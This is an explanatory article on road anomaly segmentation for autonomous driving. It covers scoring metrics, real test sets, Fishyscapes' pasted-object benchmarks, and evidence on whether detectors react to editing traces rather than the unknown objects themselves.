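# Synthetic and pasted anomalies as test data for road anomaly segmentation

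## Road anomaly segmentation, its scores, and why test anomalies are made artificially

Road anomaly segmentation is the task of marking the pixels of a driving image that show something a vehicle's perception model was not trained to recognize, such as a cow, a sofa or a tree stump. It builds on semantic segmentation, in which a neural network gives every pixel one label from a fixed list. Most researchers take that list from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 cities, most of them German. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 classes and uses 19 for scoring: person and rider; car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle; road and sidewalk; building, wall and fence; pole, traffic sign and traffic light; vegetation and terrain; and sky. It puts animals, luggage, chairs and movable bins in a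 leftover group called void, which is not scored.

For each pixel, the network computes 19 numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns each logit z into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of the exponentials of all 19 logits, and the pixel gets the label with the highest probability. None of the classes is "something else", so the network has to label a cow on the road as a known class, such as person, car or road. That label can still have a high probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Weak evidence for "person" gives a high probability if the evidence for every other class is weaker still. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) describes this overconfidence on unknown objects as a general failing of models with a closed list of classes.

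An anomaly detector therefore adds a second output, an anomaly score for each pixel, which is higher where the pixel is more likely to belong to an anomaly. Here, "anomaly" means an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, as in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), so a car in an odd colour is not an anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) instead uses "anomaly" for unusual members of known classes and calls unknown objects "out-of-distribution".

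### How detectors compute the score

The detectors that need the least computation reuse the network's own outputs. Maximum softmax takes the highest class probability and reverses its sign, so that low confidence becomes a high anomaly score. Maximum logit does the same with the highest logit, before the softmax step. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the logit because similar classes share probability between them. Suppose a pixel on the side of a bus gets a logit of 12 for bus, 12 for truck and 0 for the rest, which makes its highest probability 0.50. A pixel on a cow, which is not one of the network's classes, gets 4 for person and −1 for the other eighteen classes, which makes its highest probability 0.89. Maximum softmax therefore gives the bus a higher anomaly score than the cow, while maximum logit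 scores the bus at −12 and the cow at −4, so the cow ranks as more anomalous.

Bayesian dropout runs the network several times, each time with a random part switched off, and scores each pixel by how much the predictions vary. Embedding density fits a probability distribution to the network's internal features for ordinary street scenes and gives a high score to features that are improbable under it. Image resynthesis uses a generative model to redraw the photograph from the predicted labels alone, and scores each pixel by how much the redrawn picture differs from the original. If the network labelled a cow as road, the redrawn picture shows road where the original shows the cow.

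In outlier training, the detector is trained on example anomalies. For example, Nayal and colleagues cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and paste them at random onto Cityscapes images. They then train the network to lower its scores for every known class on those pixels.

Mask-based networks such as Mask2Former propose whole regions and classify each one, whereas older networks classify each pixel separately. *Maskomaly* (2023) counts a pixel as anomalous if it lies outside every region that the network assigns to a known class. RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up a pixel's support for all known classes and reverses the sign. Using the sum helps at borders between known classes, such as road and sidewalk. Each class has only moderate support there, so a score based only on the highest support would indicate uncertainty, but the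 support for both classes adds up to a normal total.

### Average precision and FPR95

Comparisons of detectors rely mainly on two numbers. Both start from a threshold on the anomaly score, and every pixel that scores above it is flagged. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged.

Take an invented image of 100 pixels, 5 of them anomalous, and sort the pixels from the highest anomaly score to the lowest. The anomalous ones land in places 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20. Lowering the threshold past each of them in turn gives:

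| Anomalous pixels caught | Pixels flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 8 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 25% |

Average precision (AP), where higher is better, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each row adds the same 20% of recall, so the area is the mean of the last column, 70%. Some papers call it AuPRC or AUPR. FPR95, where lower is better, is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags once the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones. With only five anomalous pixels, the threshold has to catch all five. It then flags 20 pixels, 15 of them normal, which is 15.8% of the 95 normal pixels.

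A random score spreads the anomalous pixels evenly through the ranking. At any threshold, about 5% of the flagged pixels are anomalous, because 5% of all pixels are. Precision therefore stays at about 5% at every level of recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve is also about 5%. Luck adds a few points on 100 pixels, but practically nothing on the two million pixels of a Cityscapes frame. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives the general rule that a random classifier's area equals P / (P + N), where P is the number of positives and N the number of negatives.

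AP depends on the share of anomalous pixels for good detectors too. If the toy image had ten times as many normal pixels, with scores distributed as before, FPR95 would stay at 15.8%, since 150 of 950 normal pixels would lie above the threshold. AP would drop from 70% to 47%, although the detector would separate normal and anomalous pixels as well as before. AP values from test sets with different shares of anomalous pixels are therefore not directly comparable.

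Scores also depend on which pixels are counted. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) tested one detector twice on Lost and Found, a set of German street scenes with small objects on the road. Its AP was 87.46 when scored on the road region alone, as is customary, but 0.20, barely above chance, when scored on the whole frame. FPR95 rose from 1.81 to 70.49. Some of those false alarms may be real unknown objects by the roadside, because Chan and colleagues say that the set's labels cover only the road and the anomalies, whereas de Martino and colleagues treat them as complete. Even so, a very high AP on the road region is little evidence of how many false alarms a detector raises in the rest of the frame.

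Papers also differ in how they compute a metric over a test set. Shoeb and colleagues compute it once over all pixels in the set, while Hendrycks and colleagues compute it for each image and average the results.

### Test sets with real anomalies

A real anomaly is an object that was physically in the scene when someone took the photograph, whether the photographer found it there or put it there. Four sets of such photographs are the usual comparison. The pixel shares and most other figures below come from Chan and colleagues, and the image counts for Fishyscapes come from *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023). The last column is the anomalous share of the scored pixels, which is also the AP of a random score.

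| Set | Test images | Origin | Kinds of anomaly | AP of a random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275, plus 100 for validation | Relabelled selection from Lost and Found, recorded around Stuttgart | 7 (validation) | 0.3% (validation) |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Photographs from the web, worldwide | 26 | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Objects placed on roads in Germany and Switzerland | 31 | 0.3% |
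| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | US driving images from the BDD100K collection | 3 | 1.0% |

Unlike the other datasets, BDD-Anomaly uses motorcycles, trains and bicycles as its anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues made these classes unknown by removing every image that contained them from the training data. Cityscapes includes all three as training classes, so testing on BDD-Anomaly requires a separately trained network.

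Some results look different when compared with the random scores. In Chan and colleagues' tests, an ensemble (several separately trained networks used together) scored 17.7 on RoadAnomaly21, only three points above chance. Maximum softmax scored only 5.6 on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, but that is about twenty times chance.

Test sets of real photographs rank methods differently, so any claim that an artificial set "matches real photographs" has to specify which real set it means. On RoadAnomaly21, maximised entropy, which uses outliers to train the network to give evenly spread probabilities on unknown objects, scored 85.5. SynBoost, which combines resynthesis with uncertainty measures, scored 56.4. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, SynBoost scored higher, by 64.9 to 44.3.

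Scores have risen a good deal since. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists a best AP of 96.59 on RoadAnomaly21, 95.29 on RoadObstacle21 and 93.55 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, each from a different method. In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues had already called the available benchmarks saturated and asked for new ones.

### Why researchers make anomalies

New photographs of anomalies are hard to obtain. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* that cameras seldom capture unknown objects on the road unless someone deliberately puts them there, and that existing datasets contain few images and few kinds of object. Mu and colleagues call exhaustive collection intractable. Staging is also limited, because nobody can safely place large objects in moving traffic. Shoeb and colleagues say the street scenes in current datasets are simple mainly because of safety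 rules during recording; partly hidden objects and moving ones are still missing.

People must then label the images by hand. Finely annotating a Cityscapes image took Cordts and colleagues more than an hour and a half on average, including quality control, so 1,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. A mask that separates only anomalous from normal pixels should be faster to draw, though at least three people reviewed every labelled image in Chan and colleagues' two sets. An object inserted by computer doesn't need a hand-drawn mask, because its outline is already known.

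The last advantage of an artificial test set is that its makers can add new objects at any time. Developers can tune a detector to the contents of a fixed set, knowingly or not. Chan and colleagues keep their test labels private for this reason, but still list overfitting as a risk. They also concede that their sets are far too small to represent every possible type of anomaly.

Researchers produce artificial anomalies in three ways. A pasted anomaly is an object cut from one image and blended into another, as in Fishyscapes Static and Web. A rendered anomaly is a 3D model placed in a simulated street before the image is rendered, as in StreetHazards. A generated anomaly is an object that an image generator paints into a chosen region of a photograph.

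An artificial test set is not useful if it favours the wrong detectors. Chan and colleagues dismiss the synthetic images in earlier benchmarks as unrealistic and unrepresentative of real situations. Hendrycks and colleagues object to pasting in particular, because a detector can pick out a pasted object by its edges and mismatched lighting without recognising that the object itself is anomalous.

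### Measuring whether two test sets agree

For someone choosing a detector, the order of the candidates matters more than their absolute scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders. Rank the n methods on each test set, best first, and let d be the difference between a method's two ranks. If no methods tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. For FPR95, the best method has the lowest value.

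Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. With x and y for a method's scores on the two sets, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all methods,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ).

It measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Loiseau and colleagues report Pearson's coefficient when they compare generated anomalies with real ones. The two measures can part company badly, as four invented methods show:

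| Method | AP, pasted set | AP, real set | Rank, pasted | Rank, real | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 88 | 72 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 86 | 74 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Pearson's r for the same numbers is 0.996, almost entirely because D scores far lower than the others on both sets. Without D, both coefficients are −1. A developer who relied on the 0.996 and picked the best scorer on the pasted set would get A, which ranks third of the four on real photographs.

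Conversely, if the scores on one set bunch up near 100 while the order stays the same, Spearman's coefficient remains 1 but Pearson's falls.

Rank correlation can also be high by chance when few methods are compared. Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, and 4 of those have a ρ of 0.8 or more with any fixed order, so a random ranking reaches 0.8 one time in six. With ten methods, this happens less than one time in a hundred.

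## Objects pasted into real photographs: Fishyscapes Static and Web

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) introduced three test sets for networks trained on Cityscapes. The Lost and Found set contains real anomalies, while Static and Web consist of Cityscapes photographs with anomalies pasted in. Static uses a fixed collection of objects, whereas each version of Web uses new ones from the internet.

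### How Static is made

The backgrounds come from the Cityscapes validation set, 500 labelled street photographs that developers keep out of training. Blum and colleagues see the limited variety of these scenes as an advantage, because it helps ensure that the scenes don't already contain the objects they paste. Static has 1,030 images, so each photograph must appear about twice on average.

Static takes its objects from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. It uses twelve classes that are absent from the Cityscapes class list: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. The makers discard objects that are cut off by the edge of the photograph or too small to see.

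A program then gives each object a random size and position. It keeps objects off the visible part of the recording car, and places mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. It sets no other limits, so that every pixel is about equally likely to be anomalous and a detector gains little from learning where anomalies tend to be. But many of the scenes are implausible, because an object's size does not depend on its distance from the camera and a sofa can appear halfway up a façade.

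Next, the makers adjust the cut-out, including its colours and sharpness, to look more like part of a Cityscapes picture. They follow earlier work on inserting 3D models into street photographs, but leave out the steps that need a 3D model, such as adapting shadows and lighting. A cut-out is flat, so a program cannot easily work out how sunlight in the street would fall on a cow or where its shadow would lie, and the pasted cow keeps the lighting from its original photograph.

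Some images also get synthetic fog to guard against cheating. The Cityscapes validation photographs are public, so an entrant could store all 500, find the one behind a test image and subtract it, leaving only the pasted object. Fog changes the normal pixels as well, so the subtraction no longer isolates the object. *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes*, from the pytorch-ood software library for testing detectors, illustrates how exact this subtraction would be without fog. The library downloads the public Fishyscapes images as overlays, adds them to the user's copy of Cityscapes, and labels a pixel as anomalous wherever the overlay is not zero.

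The fog is only a partial defence, since subtraction would still work on images without fog. Blum and colleagues also describe adding it only to the normal pixels, so a sharp object may appear in a hazy street, and that contrast could reveal the object.

The scoring excludes background pixels that Cityscapes labels as void, because a good detector might correctly flag objects there. This leaves about 45 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion normal ones, so a random score has an AP of about 2.4%, eight times as high as on the Lost and Found validation images. A 2048 by 1024 image has about 44,000 anomalous pixels on average, equivalent to a square about 210 pixels wide.

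Thirty images and their labels are public, and the other 1,000 images are hidden. The public images use a small group of Pascal VOC objects that does not appear in the hidden ones, which is meant to stop developers from learning the editing method from a few examples. Blum and colleagues ask developers to use the 30 images for choosing settings, not for training. To get a score on the hidden images, developers submit a program, which the benchmark's operators run.

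### How Web is made

Web uses the same kind of background, but a script collects the objects. The script searches the internet with a list of keywords for recently uploaded images with a transparent background, which supplies the object's outline. It then drops images that are too small. The only manual step is removing unsuitable pictures, such as those with decorative borders. The first version, from March 2019, had about 49 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion normal ones, close to the proportions in Static.

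Blum and colleagues planned a new version of Web every three months. They keep the submitted programs and can run them on every new version, so they can test a method on objects added after its submission. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a strict rule, under which a method gets Web scores only on images that the script collected after the submission.

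Pictures from the internet vary more in colour and quality than those in Pascal VOC, so Web needed more elaborate blending. The makers extended it in June 2019:

| Blending step | Effect | March 2019 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softer edge | The outline fades over a few pixels, unless the picture already has a soft edge | yes | yes |
| Brightness | Moves towards the average of the pixels that the object covers | yes | yes |
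| Colour | Shifts towards the colour distribution of the street photograph | by another method | yes |
| Radial motion blur | Streaks outward, as when a camera moves forward | no | yes |
| Depth blur | Blurs according to position in the image, a rough stand-in for distance | no | yes |
| Colour noise | Adds random variation, like that of a camera sensor | yes | yes |
| Glow | Imitates overexposure | no | yes |

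The softer edge comes from mixing the object's colours with the background's. Each pixel near the outline gets the value α × object + (1 − α) × background, where α falls from 1 inside the object to 0 outside it. With a hard cut-out, α jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring pixels, which leaves a sharper edge than a camera lens would normally produce.

Web changed again in January 2020, when its makers began to also paste known objects (cars, people, trucks, buses, trains and bikes) from the Cityscapes training photographs. Each image receives either an anomaly or a known object, chosen at random. The random placement and colour shift are not applied to known objects. After this change, a detector that flagged every pasted object would also raise false alarms.

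Improvements to the blending also went into the public Static images so that developers could check their effect, so these images now exist in several versions. pytorch-ood offers three, described as "not blended", "slightly blended" and "well blended", and uses the last by default. A score on "Fishyscapes Static validation" is ambiguous unless the paper specifies the version.

### The argument for a changing test

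The case for Web begins with the fact that developers cannot list in advance everything an automated vehicle will encounter on a public road. A test of the vehicle's perception should therefore include objects that nobody prepared it for.

A fixed test set is a poor way to measure whether a detector can find unfamiliar objects. Blum and colleagues consider a benchmark with public normal images A and public anomalies B. A detector can score well because it separates A from anything else, which is the goal, or because its developers trained it to separate A from B, in which case it may miss a third kind of object. The score doesn't distinguish these cases. Hiding the anomalies makes such training harder, but a fixed set still has limited variety. Over time, it may favour the methods that cope best with the objects it happens to contain.

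New test objects can come from new photographs of real scenes, from a simulator, or from pictures of objects blended into scenes that already have labels. Fishyscapes rules out new photographs because labelling them by hand is too expensive to repeat several times a year.

Fishyscapes uses blending rather than simulation because pictures of varied objects are much easier to find than 3D models with realistic surfaces, and because the street remains a real photograph. The Fishyscapes paper acknowledges that rendering gives objects physically possible positions and consistent lighting, and that researchers disagreed about which method looks more realistic.

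The argument for regular renewal is convincing, but a recently uploaded picture may show a kind of object that the detector has already learned from many other pictures. This has become more likely since 2019. For example, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) checks suspicious regions with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. Few objects that a keyword search can find will be missing from that training data.

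The crawl also returns only objects that the keywords cover, and only pictures whose background is already transparent. Every version of Web uses street scenes from Cityscapes, so it can test how well a detector handles new objects but not new places.

### Lost and Found as a check on the editing

Blum and colleagues recognized that a detector might do well on Static and Web by detecting signs of editing, and they included Lost and Found partly for this reason. They compared results on real and synthetic data to identify methods that "detect image inpainting instead of anomalies". They thought this comparison was especially important when developers tune their settings on the public images, because tuning on Static alone could adapt a detector to traces of the blending.

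A good result on Lost and Found cannot come from detecting edits, because its images are unedited. A detector that does well on Static but badly on Lost and Found may be reacting to the editing, but there are other possible reasons. Although the two sets share a camera setup, Lost and Found shows small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks, and its objects are usually very small. A detector that misses small objects would also do worse there.

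### Use of the two sets today

Web no longer appears in published comparisons. The latest version in the literature covered here dates from October, probably in 2020, and Di Biase and colleagues tested their detector SynBoost on it. Bogdoll and colleagues left Web out of their 2023 survey because it is not public, and none of the papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed below reports a result on it. It is unclear whether the operators still collect new objects.

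Static remains in use, but mostly through its 30 public images. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) still followed the intended procedure, using the public images to choose between versions of its network and then submitting the program for scoring on the hidden ones. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) mentions the 1,000 hidden images but reports its Fishyscapes results on the validation images, the only ones with accessible labels. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) and Yan and Elger also report validation results.

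The images meant for choosing settings are now used as test data. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* sets one weight in its detector to 0.7 for Static and 0.9 for Lost and Found. This suggests that the developers chose the weight using the same images on which they report their scores. In a vehicle, they would have to choose one value without knowing which objects will appear.

Thirty images are also too few to separate the best detectors. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.26 on Static, and Mu and colleagues report 97.97, with an FPR95 of 0.04%. Both results appear to come from the public images. If each of the 30 images contained one object and all the objects were the same size, each object would make up 3.3% of the anomalous pixels. An otherwise perfect detector that missed one object completely would then lose about three points of AP, which is close to the 2.7-point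 gap between the two papers.

Outlier training has also become common since 2019, and its images are made in much the same way as Static's. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, trains on Cityscapes and 46,751 outlier samples from COCO, then tests on Static and other sets. COCO includes all twelve of Static's object classes, so a detector may train on pasted cows and sofas and then be tested on different ones. Yan and Elger attribute the lead of outlier-trained methods on Static to "its synthetic nature".

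Even so, Static often gets the same weight as a set of real photographs when results are averaged. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025), for example, averages each method's results over Static and three sets with real anomalies, so 30 edited images account for a quarter of each average.

Some newer benchmarks have kept only the real part of Fishyscapes. SegmentMeIfYouCan, by Chan, Blum and colleagues, includes Lost and Found but neither Static nor Web. Computer Vision News (2022) describes it as focused on real-world images. CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024) combines the SegmentMeIfYouCan and Lost and Found test sets and adds new labels. *SAFe* (2026) uses both of these benchmarks and a third, ISSU, for its road-driving tests, but leaves out Static.

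## Does the detector find the object or the edit?

Lost and Found can show whether a detector works on images without editing traces, but not how much those traces add to its score on Static or Web. To measure that, researchers have to change the editing while keeping the task the same, or apply the editing to objects from classes the network was trained on. Fishyscapes did both, but neither test cleanly isolates the effect of the traces.

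### Giveaway cues and poor realism

A giveaway cue is an image property that results from inserting the object and raises the anomaly score on the object's pixels. The property would be missing if the same object had been in the street when the camera took the picture. Whether a property is a cue depends on the detector, because a hard outline may raise one detector's scores but not another's.

Realism describes how a picture looks to people. A sofa halfway up a façade looks absurd, but its position doesn't help a detector that scores each region mainly by its local appearance. Conversely, pixels from another camera can carry a different noise pattern, which a viewer will miss but a network may pick up. In the anomalies generated by Loiseau and colleagues, the edge of the repainted region was visible only on zooming in, and it disappeared after they added noise to the picture and had the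 generator remove that noise.

An editing step can make an image more realistic and also strengthen a cue that reveals the edit. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) presents POC, a method that paints objects into street photographs with an image generator. De Jorge and colleagues tried a final pass in which a generator lightly redraws the whole picture. In 71% of comparisons, people saw no significant improvement. In 25%, the pass made the picture clearly less realistic by adding artefacts such as illegible lettering on shops and signs. The final version of POC drops this pass and instead restores the original photograph everywhere except on and just around the object. This keeps the signs legible, but it also confines the generator's texture to roughly the pixels labelled anomalous, where a detector could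 exploit it. The rejected pass would have put some of that texture on normal pixels too.

### The objection to pasting

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that cues that give away a pasted object "trivialize the task of anomaly segmentation". They list edges, lighting, orientation and chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens leaves along edges. A cut-out keeps the fringes from its original photograph. To support their argument, they show a Fishyscapes image next to one from their own simulated set, StreetHazards, and draw arrows on parts of each scene to mark the direction of the light, estimated by eye. The arrows point in inconsistent directions in the Fishyscapes image. They add that image forensics can detect such edits, citing Johnson and Farid's 2005 method for detecting forgeries from inconsistent lighting and a 2018 neural network by Zhou and colleagues that learns signs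 of manipulation.

This shows that the cues exist, but not that anomaly detectors use them. Forensic methods are designed to detect manipulation, whereas a segmentation network learns to tell cars from roads. Hendrycks and colleagues ran their detectors on StreetHazards and on real photographs, not on Fishyscapes. Fishyscapes Static was also not trivial in 2019, when Blum and colleagues reported an AP of 12.9 for maximum softmax and 62.1 for the best method, compared with 2.5 for a random score.

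The objection applies more strongly to outlier training. When every pasted pixel in the training images is labelled "anomaly", the outline of a cut-out predicts the label as well as the object does, and nothing in training favours learning the object over the outline. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* warns that copy-pasted training images predispose a model to overfitting, and attributes this to their lack of realism. But realism may be the wrong thing to fix, because a network could learn an equally bad shortcut from realistic images if they all carried the same invisible trace.

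Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid cues that reveal the edit by rendering the object together with the scene, which gives it consistent lighting and edges. They concede that the sizes and positions of their objects may be unnatural, so they too treat these cues as a separate problem from realism.

Fishyscapes accepts the risk that a detector will find the edit instead of the object, in exchange for a test that can be renewed. It addresses this risk with a comparison with Lost and Found, improved blending and pasted known objects.

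### Better blending in June 2019

Blum and colleagues tested eleven anomaly scores, all based on the segmentation network DeepLab-v3+, on the March 2019 version of Web and on the June version, which has improved blending. Five of the scores measure how unusual the network's internal features are.

| Score | Based on feature density | AP, March | AP, June | FPR95, March | FPR95, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
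| Maximum softmax | no | 17.7 | 17.8 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| Softmax entropy | no | 23.6 | 23.8 | 33.4 | 37.8 |
| Entropy training on void pixels | no | 33.8 | 43.9 | 21.8 | 20.6 |
| Void as an extra class | no | 52.9 | 56.8 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Bayesian DeepLab (dropout) | no | 52.1 | 54.7 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | no | 27.7 | 43.6 | 93.6 | 78.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, relative to class | yes | 20.4 | 16.1 | – | – |
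| Nearest neighbours | yes | 50.4 | 36.5 | 13.7 | 33.1 |
| Learned density, single layer | yes | 61.2 | 30.4 | 10.8 | 34.6 |
| Learned density, weighted layers | yes | 73.2 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 26.5 |
| Learned density, minimum over layers | yes | 78.9 | 41.9 | 9.3 | 47.1 |

AP fell for all five density scores and for none of the others. The share of anomalous pixels cannot explain the drop, because it rose slightly, from 2.6% to 2.8%. FPR95 changed just as much. The minimum variant wrongly flagged 9% of normal pixels in March and almost half in June.

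The improved blending also reordered the methods. The three learned-density scores took the top three places in March, but in June the void class and Bayesian DeepLab ranked above all of them. Rank agreement between the two versions was only 0.5, although both use the same kind of background and the same procedure for finding objects. On the unedited photographs of Lost and Found, the void class (10.3) and Bayesian DeepLab (9.8) again ranked above every density score (at most 4.7).

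### Why feature density reacts to blending

At each position in an image, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, the feature vector z. The learned-density method models these vectors with a normalizing flow, a reversible function g that turns z into a vector η with a simple bell-shaped distribution. The probability of z then follows from

log p(z) = log p(η) + log |det(∂g/∂z)|,

where the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around z. The anomaly score is −log p(z). The flow learns only from unedited Cityscapes training photographs, about 22 million vectors for a typical layer, so it has never met a blended outline or a cut-out from another camera.

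A density-based anomaly score reflects everything unusual about a feature vector, whether or not it relates to the type of object. Suppose z has only two components, object type and sharpness, which follow independent standard Gaussians in normal scenes. Up to a constant, the anomaly score is then half the sum of their squares. A real cow that is 3 standard deviations out in type and 0.5 in sharpness scores 4.6. A badly pasted car that is 0.5 out in type and 4 in sharpness scores 8.1, so the familiar car is rated more anomalous than the cow. A badly pasted cow, 3 out in type and 4 in sharpness, scores 12.5, which falls to 5.0 if better blending reduces its sharpness deviation to 1.

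Softmax and dropout scores depend on the class predictions instead. Blurred and sharp cars get the same label in training, which encourages the network to discard sharpness by the time it predicts a class. The single-layer density score uses features from DeepLab's decoder, which combines deep features with fine detail from an early layer. That detail probably preserves traces of an edit.

Fishyscapes later concluded that the density methods had been picking up blending artefacts in March. This is the most likely explanation, but the comparison was not controlled, because the June version also contained new objects. If these had been harder for every method to detect, the other six scores should have fallen too. But they may have been harder for density methods in particular, for instance because their surfaces looked more like those in ordinary street scenes.

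Besides removing traces of editing, the new blending steps changed how the objects look. Shifting a cow's colours towards those of the street makes the cow look more ordinary, and a real cow would not be altered this way. Some of the drop may therefore come from objects being harder to distinguish from the street. Several steps also changed at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. A cleaner experiment would paste the same objects into the same places with both procedures.

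### Known objects inserted in the same way

In a test set where every inserted object is an anomaly, novelty and editing always occur together. Two kinds of image can separate them:

| | Physically in the scene | Inserted by the editor |
|---|---|---|
| **Known object, such as a car** | ordinary street photograph | control for editing |
| **Unknown object, such as a cow** | real anomaly | pasted or generated anomaly |

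An inserted car should score about the same as a real car if the detector responds to novelty, and about the same as the inserted cow if it responds to edits.

The January 2020 version of Web includes this control. Its makers reported that the pasted known objects had no effect on the density methods, and took this as a sign that the June blending had fixed the problem. However, known objects skip the random placement and the colour shift, so the control cannot expose a detector that reacts to odd positions or recolouring. They also come from Cityscapes training photographs, taken with the same camera as the background, so they mostly lack the differences in noise, lens or image quality that give away a picture from the internet. The control mainly tests whether a detector reacts to the outline or to the blur and noise that the blending adds.

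The usual metrics are also poor at revealing whether a detector finds edits rather than anomalous objects. If half the inserted pixels belonged to known objects, a detector that flagged every inserted pixel and nothing else would have an AP of about 50, close to the best June result, because half of what it flagged would be anomalous. Its FPR95 would be just over 1%, because inserted known objects make up only about that share of the normal pixels. The best FPR95 in June was 14.7%, so this detector would win easily on the metric meant to reflect safety. Reporting the average score on inserted known objects separately would expose the problem.

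Loiseau and colleagues tested this directly by painting cars into Cityscapes scenes with the procedure they use for anomalies. They compared how segmentation networks responded to these cars, to real cars and to generated unknown objects. The networks' responses to the generated cars were close to their responses to real cars and far from their responses to unknown objects. Evidently, a generator's texture alone was not enough to make an object look anomalous to these networks.

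The result covers only one class, and cars are among the most common objects in the training data. The networks might be less confident about a generated bicycle or train. The study also computes its anomaly scores from the networks' class outputs, using entropy or maximum logit. In Fishyscapes, the AP of the two softmax scores barely changed with the blending, so such scores are probably among the least sensitive to editing. The control does not cover methods that use feature density or outlier training, where the risk of detecting the edit is greater.

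Their procedure has another, perhaps unintended, safeguard. The generator repaints a square region, but the anomaly label covers only the object inside it. A detector that reacted to repainted texture would also flag the normal pixels around the object, which would lower its AP. POC largely loses this safeguard because it restores the original pixels around the object.

POC's test sets contain 25 kinds of anomaly and, as a control, six known classes: rider, bicycle, motorcycle, bus, person and car. Known and unknown objects go through the same generator and blending, which makes this a fairer control than the one in Web. However, POC reports only overall results, without separate scores for the inserted known objects, so a detector's partial reaction to editing could go unnoticed for the reasons above.

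Their training experiments provide some indirect evidence. They trained three detectors either on pasted COCO objects or on the same kinds of object painted in by POC. As expected, POC training usually gave the best results on POC's own test sets. On the Cityscapes version, it raised the AP of RPL, a detector that adds an anomaly module to a frozen segmentation network, from 88.4 to 94.3. If this gain came only from learning the generator's traces, it should disappear on unedited photographs. But on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which contains unedited photographs, RPL rose from 58.4 to 69.2, and the other two detectors gained about eight points each. On RoadAnomaly21, which also contains real photographs, RPL fell from 78.3 to 68.0.

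Training on POC's painted-in objects instead of pasted ones raised RPL's AP on Static from 89.6 to 95.1 and RbA's from 72.2 to 77.6. If the detectors trained on pasted objects had done well on Static mainly by recognising paste marks, this change should have lowered their scores, so the result counts against that explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because POC softens the border of each object, and a soft border may resemble Static's blending more than a hard COCO cut-out does.

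### Direct tests since 2025

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tests for editing traces more directly, though with open-vocabulary detectors, which draw boxes around objects that match a text prompt instead of scoring pixels. To check whether such a detector reacts to synthetic content as such, the paper replaces the object with noise patterns, or with a patterned frame that has sharp edges but no content. Another condition, "Removed", checks whether the transition between original and repainted pixels is enough to trigger a detection. Unlike tests with inserted cars, these tests can separate a reaction to edges from a reaction to texture. They would work just as well for pixel-wise anomaly scores, since any rise in the score on an empty repainted patch would have to come from the edit.

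Testing on real photographs shows whether a detector trained on edited images can find objects without editing traces. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained object detectors on street scenes with painted-in anomalies, which they labelled as one additional class. On the real photographs of RoadObstacle21, one of these detectors found 474 of 557 unknown objects, while a comparable detector trained only on known objects found 142. The test photographs contain no editing traces, so the detector trained on edited images must have learned something about the objects themselves, or about what an obstacle on a road looks like. It is still unknown how much editing traces would raise its score on edited images.

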